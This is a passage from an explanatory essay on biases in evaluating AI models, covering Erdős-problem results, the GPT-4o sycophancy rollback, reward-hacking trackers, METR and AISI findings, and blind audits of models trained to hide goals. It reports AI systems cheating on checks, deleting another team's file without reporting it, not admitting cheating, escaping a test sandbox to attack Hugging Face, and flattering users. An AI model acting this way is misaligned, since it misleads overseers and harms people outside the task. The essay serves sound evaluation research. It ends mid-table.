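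A few projects have counted the failures too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, begun by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, in which only 1% to 2% succeeded. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind published the results of testing a model on 700 problems listed as open. Quanta Magazine reports four new solutions and nine old ones that the model found in the literature, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives five new and eight old. On either count, fewer than 1% of the attempts led to a new solution.

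The number of successes can be disputed even when the number of attempts is known. In May, another DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved nine of 353 open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine were statements from seven different problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. In other cases it had settled some parts of a problem, or a variant of it.

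Bloom had criticised the use of his list as a measure of AI progress, partly because many of the problems were obscure and fairly easy. So for FrontierMath Erdős, he chose 68 conjectures in advance for their difficulty and interest. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with 72 hours and a budget of $300. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

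This 3% isn't a success rate for mathematics in general, because Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting problems from those still open in August 2026, after AI systems had solved many of the others. The Lean requirement may also have hidden some successes, because a model could find a correct argument but run out of money while rebuilding the background theorems that Lean's library lacked.

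### Does a 3% score mean a 3% chance?

The calculation with 100 users assumed that every attempt had the same chance of success. Adamczewski and Bloom's data show how wrong this can be for a set of different problems. They gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. Including the original test, the results were:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
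| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 |

The model succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or about 7%. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success, six successes out of six on Problem 74 would be almost impossible. The model could evidently solve two problems reliably and three some of the time. The other 56 are harder to judge individually because each was attempted only about three times. In three attempts, a problem that the model could solve one time in ten would still go unsolved 73% of the time (0.9³).

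Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". A report that GPT-6 Astra had settled it would be true and impressive, but could omit that the model failed in half of its attempts. One of its two successes, on the original test, didn't count towards the score because it cost $405. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, compared with an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution on the original test.

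### Successes that selection cannot explain

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. No selection effect can explain this success away, because a correct proof remains correct however many other attempts failed, and there was no forgotten solution to find. The problem was not neglected either, since mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

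Selection is a serious worry when a weak model could succeed by luck, as on a multiple-choice question, but a model can't prove the Riemann hypothesis by guessing. We still can't infer from the proof how often Claude would succeed on other famous problems, or how well it would have done without Alpöge's guidance.

Many verified successes also establish that a model's abilities are broad, which a single success can't do. In October 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to more than 100 mathematical problems. One of the problems was a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which Tim Santens had considered "complete science fiction", as he wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Even if OpenAI tried 5,000 problems to get 100 solutions, a success rate of 2%, mathematicians would still have 100 new results.

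Such achievements do not, however, show that the models are dependable at ordinary work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list of feats from testing, including three working electronic devices designed from scratch and solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. The list does not include the number of attempts. In the same month, the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 and five other models real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities.

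### Collections of failures

People also collect mistakes. If a model gets 1% of simple sums wrong and users ask it a million, they will have 10,000 errors to choose from. Twenty screenshots of wrong sums would look much the same whether the model failed 1% of the time or 30%.

One verified failure proves that a model isn't perfectly reliable, which matters a great deal if a single mistake could be disastrous. But it doesn't prove that the model is weak in general, because a language model that fails at something easy for people may still succeed at something they find hard.

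Famous failures also go out of date, unlike proofs, because a later version of a model may not make the same error. djbinder recalls that only a few years ago people were mocking the best models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. Somebody who formed an opinion then and never revisited it would have been badly unprepared for the mathematics models were doing in 2026.

A later model's right answer to a famous question, such as how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", is weak evidence that earlier models' weakness has been fixed, because the answer may have been in its training text. New questions of the same kind, such as counting letters in words that aren't well-known examples, are a better test.

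### Reports that include the failures

OpenAI fairly described its published examples of scientists using GPT-5 as "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample". Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives success rates instead. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success ranged from 79% for checking on training runs to 25% for complex code that runs finished models.

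With a range this wide, the overall rate depends heavily on which tasks people hand over. Suppose one team gives its agents 80 checks on training runs and 20 of the difficult coding tasks, while another does the reverse:

| Team | Calculation | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly checks | 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% | 68% |
| Mostly coding | 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% | 36% |

The agents are equally good in both teams. OpenAI's researchers also chose what to delegate, and may have handed over harder work as the agents improved. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore understate the agents' progress, or overstate it if the researchers had learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

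A fixed set of tasks avoids this problem. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

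| Date | Best result | Accepted | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 35 of 218 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

In October 2025, the best agent completed six of 240 projects to a standard that a client would have paid for. By November 2026, the best agent completed about 99 of the 240. An enthusiast could have shown people only the six successes from 2025, and a sceptic could have shown only the 141 or so failures from 2026. Every example would have been genuine, but neither collection would have shown how low the success rate was at first or how much it rose in 13 months.

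The July figure covers only 218 projects because American export controls interrupted the test. The Center for AI Safety calculated that if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of second-placed Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%. Readers can make this kind of check only if they know how many tasks are missing.

Some of the improvement came from how the testers ran the models. By July, they had added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. The scores therefore measure what a model could do with a particular set-up and budget, which is also what a customer would want to know.

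The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human judges with AI, which would have been much cheaper. The AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5 by almost three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

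## Why do evaluations miss failures that nobody expected?

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent fails at 240 freelance projects, but not how often it would fail at other work. People who search for a model's failures face the same difficulty. They decide which failures to look for, write the prompts, choose a scoring rule, interpret strange results and decide when to stop. At each step they rely on what they expect the model to do, so they can easily miss a kind of failure they didn't think of.

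### Testing only for the failures people fear

Suppose a bank is about to replace its customer-service chatbot with a new version. The staff worry that it might reveal other customers' details, quote wrong interest rates or be rude, so they write 100 test prompts for each. The old version fails 30 of the 300 tests and the new one fails only three. Nobody thinks to test whether the chatbot agrees with customers who have misunderstood their contracts. In 100,000 real conversations, the failures might look like this:

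| Failure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The three kinds that the bank tested for | 200 | 20 |
| Agreeing with a customer's mistake about a contract | 800 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 |

The new version fails 90% fewer tests, but customers run into only 8% fewer failures. The contract problem has become more common, perhaps because the staff trained the chatbot to be more polite.

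The bank used a positive test strategy, as Wason's students did with their number triples. Each of the 300 tests could have shown that a particular fear was unfounded, but 3,000 more of the same kind would not have revealed the contract problem.

Testing for feared failures still makes sense, especially when they are dangerous and rare. If one customer in 10,000 tries to get into somebody else's account, a random sample of 300 conversations will probably contain no such attempt, so the staff have to write some themselves. This is a mistake only if they treat the pass rate on these tests as an estimate of how often the chatbot fails overall.

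An evaluation can test for the right failure and still miss it because of the prompts it uses. Someone worried about leaks will probably write the kind of request they expect from a thief. The chatbot could refuse all of these and still read out an old man's balance to a caller who says she is his daughter and needs to pay his heating bill.

### How much do 300 clean tests prove?

Random sampling makes the bank less dependent on its own fears. Suppose the staff pick 300 real conversations at random, read them all and find no failures. If the chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of finding no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance equals 5% when

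*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails in less than about 1% of conversations. At any higher rate, a sample with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives almost the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of tests.

A 1% limit leaves room for a lot of failures:

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 random tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once | Failures in a million conversations |
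|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | About 30,000 | 100 |

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would happen 50,000 times a week, and a random sample of 300 conversations would miss it 97% of the time.

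The 1% limit also applies only to the kind of conversation that the staff sampled. If they took all 300 from a quiet week in January, the limit doesn't cover the week when the bank raises its mortgage rates and thousands of anxious customers write in.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the reader notices every failure. Testers often write prompts by changing the names and numbers in a template. If the chatbot treats all versions of a template alike, 300 prompts from ten templates amount to ten tests, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. If the tests are independent but the reader notices only half of the failures, the limit is 2%.

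### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

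Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update:

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality | Generally good results |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts on the model's behaviour | Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
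| Launch test for sycophancy | No such test existed |

A few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong with an OpenAI update that had otherwise shown good results. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

Those users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so they would probably have liked the update whether it made the model more helpful or just more flattering. The A/B test therefore couldn't show whether the testers were right to feel uneasy about it.

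OpenAI's safety tests were also unlikely to catch the problem, because they dealt mostly with users trying to do direct harm. A sycophantic model endangers people with no bad intentions, such as someone who asks whether to leave a job or stop a treatment. OpenAI said afterwards that people were using ChatGPT for very personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

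A company can know about a danger and still have no launch test for it. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned this work into a test that an update had to pass. The testers who disliked the new tone also didn't explicitly identify it as sycophancy.

Ordinary use exposed the problem quickly. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

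In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its longer account of 2 May, it added that it had not tested for sycophancy and had overruled its testers. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good.

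The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user comparisons over its testers. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it did not report in either of its accounts how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that then turned out well. If they complained every time, their complaints were weak evidence. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days to find out what was bothering them, which would have been much less disruptive than withdrawing the update from hundreds of millions of people.

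### What a finished task can hide

Users of ChatGPT could read the flattery in its replies. But when an agent carries out a long task, the user often sees only the result, which may look the same whether the agent did the work properly or cheated. Researchers call such cheating *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

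In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing its own measurements of this behaviour. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several programming teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have counted this as a success.

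Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows eight of them, with some figures from Faisal's article:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
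| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences near the top of the table are uncertain. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%.

An average over 25 scenarios can also conceal where a model cheats. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would encounter cheating far more often with the first model than with the second, which would rarely cheat. Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment, so readers can check for this.

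Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so a low score shows only that a model seldom cheats in the situations they thought of. The tracker ranks models differently on *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted these attacks best, although Google's Gemini 4 models had cheated in 8% to 19.5% of runs.

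Some agents also make cheating harder to discover. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents in the collection managed to erase the evidence from their logs, so a person who read the logs could have caught them all, but most users look at the finished work instead.

### How the scoring rule can decide the result

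When evaluators discover that an agent has cheated, they have to decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

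| How METR could score the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The same runs can support an estimate of 11 hours or of more than 270, depending on how cheating is scored. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, because an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

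METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend in AI progress that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. It was sensible for METR to use what it already knew, but its conclusion then relied heavily on prior expectations when it was supposed to rely on the measurement. This approach could easily miss a model that had broken with the trend.

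Testers can also change how much models cheat by rewording the prompt. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles, in which an agent has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a program. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They got the other answers in ways such as looking up published solutions or searching the test's own files.

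Kouremetis then repeated the test with a prompt that listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although it rose for four of the models. An evaluation with only the original prompt would have measured almost four times as much cheating as one with only the strict prompt.

Earlier checks had made cheating look negligible. Kouremetis cites one that found it in 0.3% of logs from the same collection of puzzles, and says the problem is really at least ten times worse. But the two figures come from different models and tools, and Kouremetis also counted failed attempts to cheat. His agents could search the web, and the original prompt didn't forbid looking up solutions. So some of what he counts as cheating was a sensible way to follow the instructions, even though it made the scores useless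 as a measure of hacking skill.

### Which results get a second look?

Evaluators can't read everything an agent does, so they tend to investigate results that surprise them. This can bias a score even if they correct every error they find. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60 of 100 tasks. Software bugs make it fail ten of these, and loopholes let it pass ten others that it can't solve, so its raw score is still 60. What happens next depends on what the evaluator expected:

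| What the evaluator investigates | What she corrects | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 60 |
| Failures, because she expected the model to do better | Ten bugs | 70 |
| Successes, because she expected it to do worse | Ten loopholes | 50 |
| Both | All 20 errors | 60 |

An evaluator who fixes only the bugs can make ten valid corrections and end up with a worse estimate than if she had left the score alone. Someone who reads only the final pass rate can't tell that this has happened. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes the practice of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that bugs can make a task unsolvable and that a pass rate doesn't reveal this. AISI increasingly reads the records of what agents did as well as counting their successes.

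People who review these records usually start with the cases that software has flagged. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat its software detected, but it acknowledges that the software may have missed others. Checking flagged cases removes false alarms but doesn't find what the software missed. To estimate how much it misses, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

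Asking the model doesn't help much. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in 2026, reports that every model in its analysis tried to cheat on some hacking tasks. When AISI asked the models about it, they didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes any capability result and knows of no cheat that has got through, but it wouldn't know about any that its review missed.

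AISI also describes discovering an unexpected failure by accident. A mistake in setting up one hacking test had made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. An evaluator who saw only a failed run, and then discovered the faulty set-up, would have had good reason to discard it.

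During another hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Faisal. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. The test was meant to measure how well the agents could hack, and its score would not have included an attack on an uninvolved company.

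### Stopping before the model succeeds

An evaluator who expects a model to be weak can miss something it can do. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 30% of attempts. A sceptic gives up after three failures, while an enthusiast gives up after ten. The sceptic has a 34% chance (0.7³) of concluding that the model can't do the task, compared with 3% (0.7¹⁰) for the enthusiast. The two can therefore disagree about the model even if both report their results accurately.

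*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, for example with better prompts or extra tools. Doing too little of it is called *under-elicitation*. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating a model, which matters most when they are looking for dangerous abilities.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, using a simple *scaffold* (the program that gives a model its tools and instructions). The model solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best one published for it.

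The researchers chose the simple scaffold for consistency and presented its result as a conservative estimate, so low expectations didn't cause this gap. Part of the gap may also be specific to that test, since the best scaffolds often use prior knowledge about the problems. But anyone who saw only the 33% result would have seriously underrated the model.

Expectations played a larger part in how evaluators limited the length of their tests. They normally stop an agent after a set number of tokens to keep costs down. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that evaluators who set these limits assume a larger budget wouldn't change the result much. This was reasonable for older models, which tended to get stuck early. But from November 2025, the best models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks.

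In early 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular let the models run longer and found that they could solve about 8% of AISI's tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and at most $60. A full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each, so evaluators had a financial reason to stop early, in addition to their outdated belief about what they would miss.

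A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks, which need the most tokens. AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates how long a hacking task can be before the best models' success rate falls below 80%. The estimate was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

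The token budget also affected estimates of how fast AI was improving. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, still using the 2.5-million-token budget. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than even this faster trend predicted. An evaluator who judged those two models mainly by the trend, as METR partly had to do with GPT-5.6 Sol, would have underrated them.

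Giving a model more compute doesn't always reveal more ability. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model that AISI examined stopped improving within its usual compute budget. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps mainly when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. A low score is much better evidence of weakness if the evaluator has raised the budget and seen no improvement. If the score was still rising when testing stopped, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

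## Which evaluation designs reduce these biases?

A larger token budget corrects one way of underrating a model. Other biases depend on what evaluators see, when they see it and which cases they try, so the remedies change those things:

| Design | Bias it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the model's answer | Automation bias | The checker has to do the work herself |
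| Hide which model wrote the answer | Expectations about the author | Very little |
| Check facts one at a time, apart from style | Halo effect of fluent or confident writing | Much more time per answer |
| Write down predictions and scoring rules in advance | Confirmation bias in reading the results | Less freedom to adapt |
| Sample real conversations at random | Testing only for expected failures | Access to private data |
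| Decide by coin flip who uses the model | Misjudging how much it helps | Pay, and finding people who will work without AI |

### Judging an answer without being led by it

A checker who writes down her own answer before reading the model's has a record that the model can't have influenced. Suppose that she answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70% right, the model gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated:

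| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 63 | 27 |
| Model is wrong | 7 | 3 |

Her answers differ from the model's on 34 questions, which include seven of the model's ten errors. She can investigate those 34 instead of rechecking all 100. She will miss the three questions that both got wrong, and she will miss more if she and the model rely on the same misleading sources.

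Recording an opinion before seeing the model's answer doesn't prevent bias by itself. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study did this by giving a probability, but in the longer experiment they still became more confident in the model's wrong answers, perhaps because many knew little about the subjects. The method should help most when the checker knows the subject or has time to research it. A direct test would randomly assign some checkers to research the question before seeing the answer and others to research it afterwards.

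Hiding the author's identity, or *blinding*, has better evidence, because people's choices between the same texts clearly changed when Zhu and colleagues swapped the labels. According to Elangovan and colleagues, the order of the answers can also identify a model, and if one model's answers always appear on the left, a rater's first impression of that model can affect all her later ratings. They recommend shuffling the sequence of tasks and the position of the answers. A rater may still recognise a model she uses every day by its style.

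Blinding also helps people who investigate strange results. Reviewers who don't know which model produced a failure can't try harder to excuse the failures of a model they prefer.

An evaluator can separate facts from style by listing the claims in an answer and giving them to a checker who never sees the whole text. The evidence for this is indirect. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in ordinary answers almost five times as often as their paid raters did, which shows how much quick readers miss, but not how much more they would catch with a list of claims. Checking ten claims for two minutes each takes 20 minutes, whereas those raters typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers. Statistical style adjustment takes far less time, but it can't distinguish padding from useful detail.

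A list of claims taken from an answer also can't include anything the answer left out. To catch omissions, the checker needs a second list of what a complete answer should contain, and someone has to write that list before reading the model's answer.

### Predictions and coin flips

Evaluators who have seen a disappointing result can usually find a reason not to count it. They can guard against this by writing down, before the test, the score they expect, how many attempts the model will get, how they will treat cheating and which results they will inspect. For example, METR usually counts cheating as failure, so it couldn't choose whichever time horizon it preferred for GPT-5.6 Sol, although this rule didn't make the resulting figure accurate.

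Written predictions also show whose judgement deserves attention. If OpenAI's testers had recorded, before each update to GPT-4o, how likely they thought it was to cause serious problems, OpenAI could have checked in April 2025 how often their unease had been justified. METR collected developers' forecasts in its 2025 trial, so it could see that their estimate afterwards had barely changed from their forecast. Predictions take only minutes to write, but they cover only outcomes that somebody has thought of.

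Evaluators need a randomised comparison to measure benefit, because people can prefer a tool that serves them worse. Elangovan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which participants preferred a two-level menu, even though a one-level menu was much faster and led to fewer errors. For a model that drafts emails, they recommend measuring how long people spend on their emails as well as asking which drafts they like.

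In METR's trial, such a measurement cost roughly $74,000 in pay (246 tasks at about two hours each and $150 an hour), and the estimate was still imprecise. Halving the width of its confidence interval would take about four times as many tasks. In its next experiment, METR also found that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### Sampling from real use

Randomly chosen real conversations can contain failures that no test designer imagined. Before a release, OpenAI replays such conversations with the new model writing the replies. According to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the two main remaining problems are simulating enough conversations and noticing the misbehaviour in them. OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* adds that the company can cover more failures by using more computing power instead of having people write more tests.

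The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that this method revealed an unexpected failure, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while telling users it had searched the web. The researchers say the simulation would have caught this before release.

Real conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that detects a test may behave better than it normally would. When researchers asked a model whether it was being tested, it correctly identified standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time, but it labelled only 5.4% of real conversations, and a similarly low share of simulated ones, as tests.

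Random sampling still misses rare failures, and people may ask a new model for things they never asked the old one. Evaluation is also harder for outsiders because developers hold the conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that governments and independent researchers also need a way to evaluate models under realistic conditions.

To find failures, OpenAI has models search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. This is a sensible way to find failures that annoy people, but it would probably miss much sycophancy, because people tend to enjoy it.

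### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Random sampling is particularly inefficient when both the content a program looks for and the program's mistakes are rare. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and a program correctly classifies 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it. Among 20,000 random pages, 20 contain hate speech and the program misses one. A reviewer would have to read all 20,000 pages to find the missed one, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the program had wrongly flagged.

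In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find pages that a program for detecting hate speech would misclassify. At first, workers earned a bonus for any error, but they waited from a few minutes to a few hours to learn whether they had found one. When the researchers began showing the program's verdict at once, workers submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. The researchers therefore made missed hate speech a separate task and paid more when the program was more confident in its wrong answer. A worker could earn up to 50 cents for a page of hate speech that the program rated harmless with full confidence.

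They tested the game on a hate-speech program and an adult-content program. For comparison, people checked a sample of pages drawn equally from every level of the program's confidence:

| Program | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among pages submitted in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

In a quarter of the errors found through the game, the program had been completely confident that the page was harmless, whereas in most of the errors from the sample it had been unsure. The game's errors also formed patterns, since a new program trained on some of them could classify others well. But a program trained on errors from either method did poorly on errors from the other, so each method found problems that the other missed.

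The percentages don't show which method takes less work, because a player could look through many pages and submit only the promising ones. They also don't measure how often the program fails in ordinary use. To apply the method to a chatbot, an evaluator would need a measure of the chatbot's confidence, which users normally can't see, and trusted judges who can recognise a mistake. Recognising a mistake is much harder with a legal argument than with a page of hate speech.

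Later researchers gave workers more guidance. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes showing workers a simple rule that approximates how a program makes its confident predictions. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) report finding confident errors more efficiently than the best existing methods on three datasets. Looking for exceptions among the cases a rule covers is a positive test, and it works here because the aim is to expose a rule that is too broad.

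### Planting a flaw and hiding it from the auditors

When auditors find nothing wrong with a model, it may have no flaws or they may have missed one. A blind audit tests the auditors by giving them a model with a flaw that only the organisers know about. In a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, the organisers trained a model to exploit errors in its reward system and to conceal this aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams discovered the aim.

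Four teams are too few to measure how good human auditors are, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the test once they know the answer, whereas an AI agent can start again from the same point as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with tools for examining the model and its training data solved the same problem 13% of the time, and that it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents separately and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

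Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 models, planting each of 14 behaviours in four different ways. The behaviours included agreeing with users who are wrong and secretly favouring Russia's interests. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, which is generous because a real auditor wouldn't know which of the ten to believe.

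The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

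### How many failures remain?

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults the testers have missed. Suppose an organiser plants 20 faults in a system, and the testers find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. They found 60% of the planted faults, so if they found the same share of the real ones, the system has 30/0.6 = 50 real faults, and the testers have missed about 20.

With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is rough. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would leave between 7 and 53 faults undiscovered. Planting more faults narrows this range but doesn't correct a more serious error. The organiser can plant only faults she can imagine, and the testers have probably imagined them too. If so, they find planted faults more easily than real ones.

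Suppose the testers find 60% of familiar faults but only 10% of unfamiliar ones, and all 20 planted faults are familiar:

| Kind of real fault | Found | Detection rate | Actual number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
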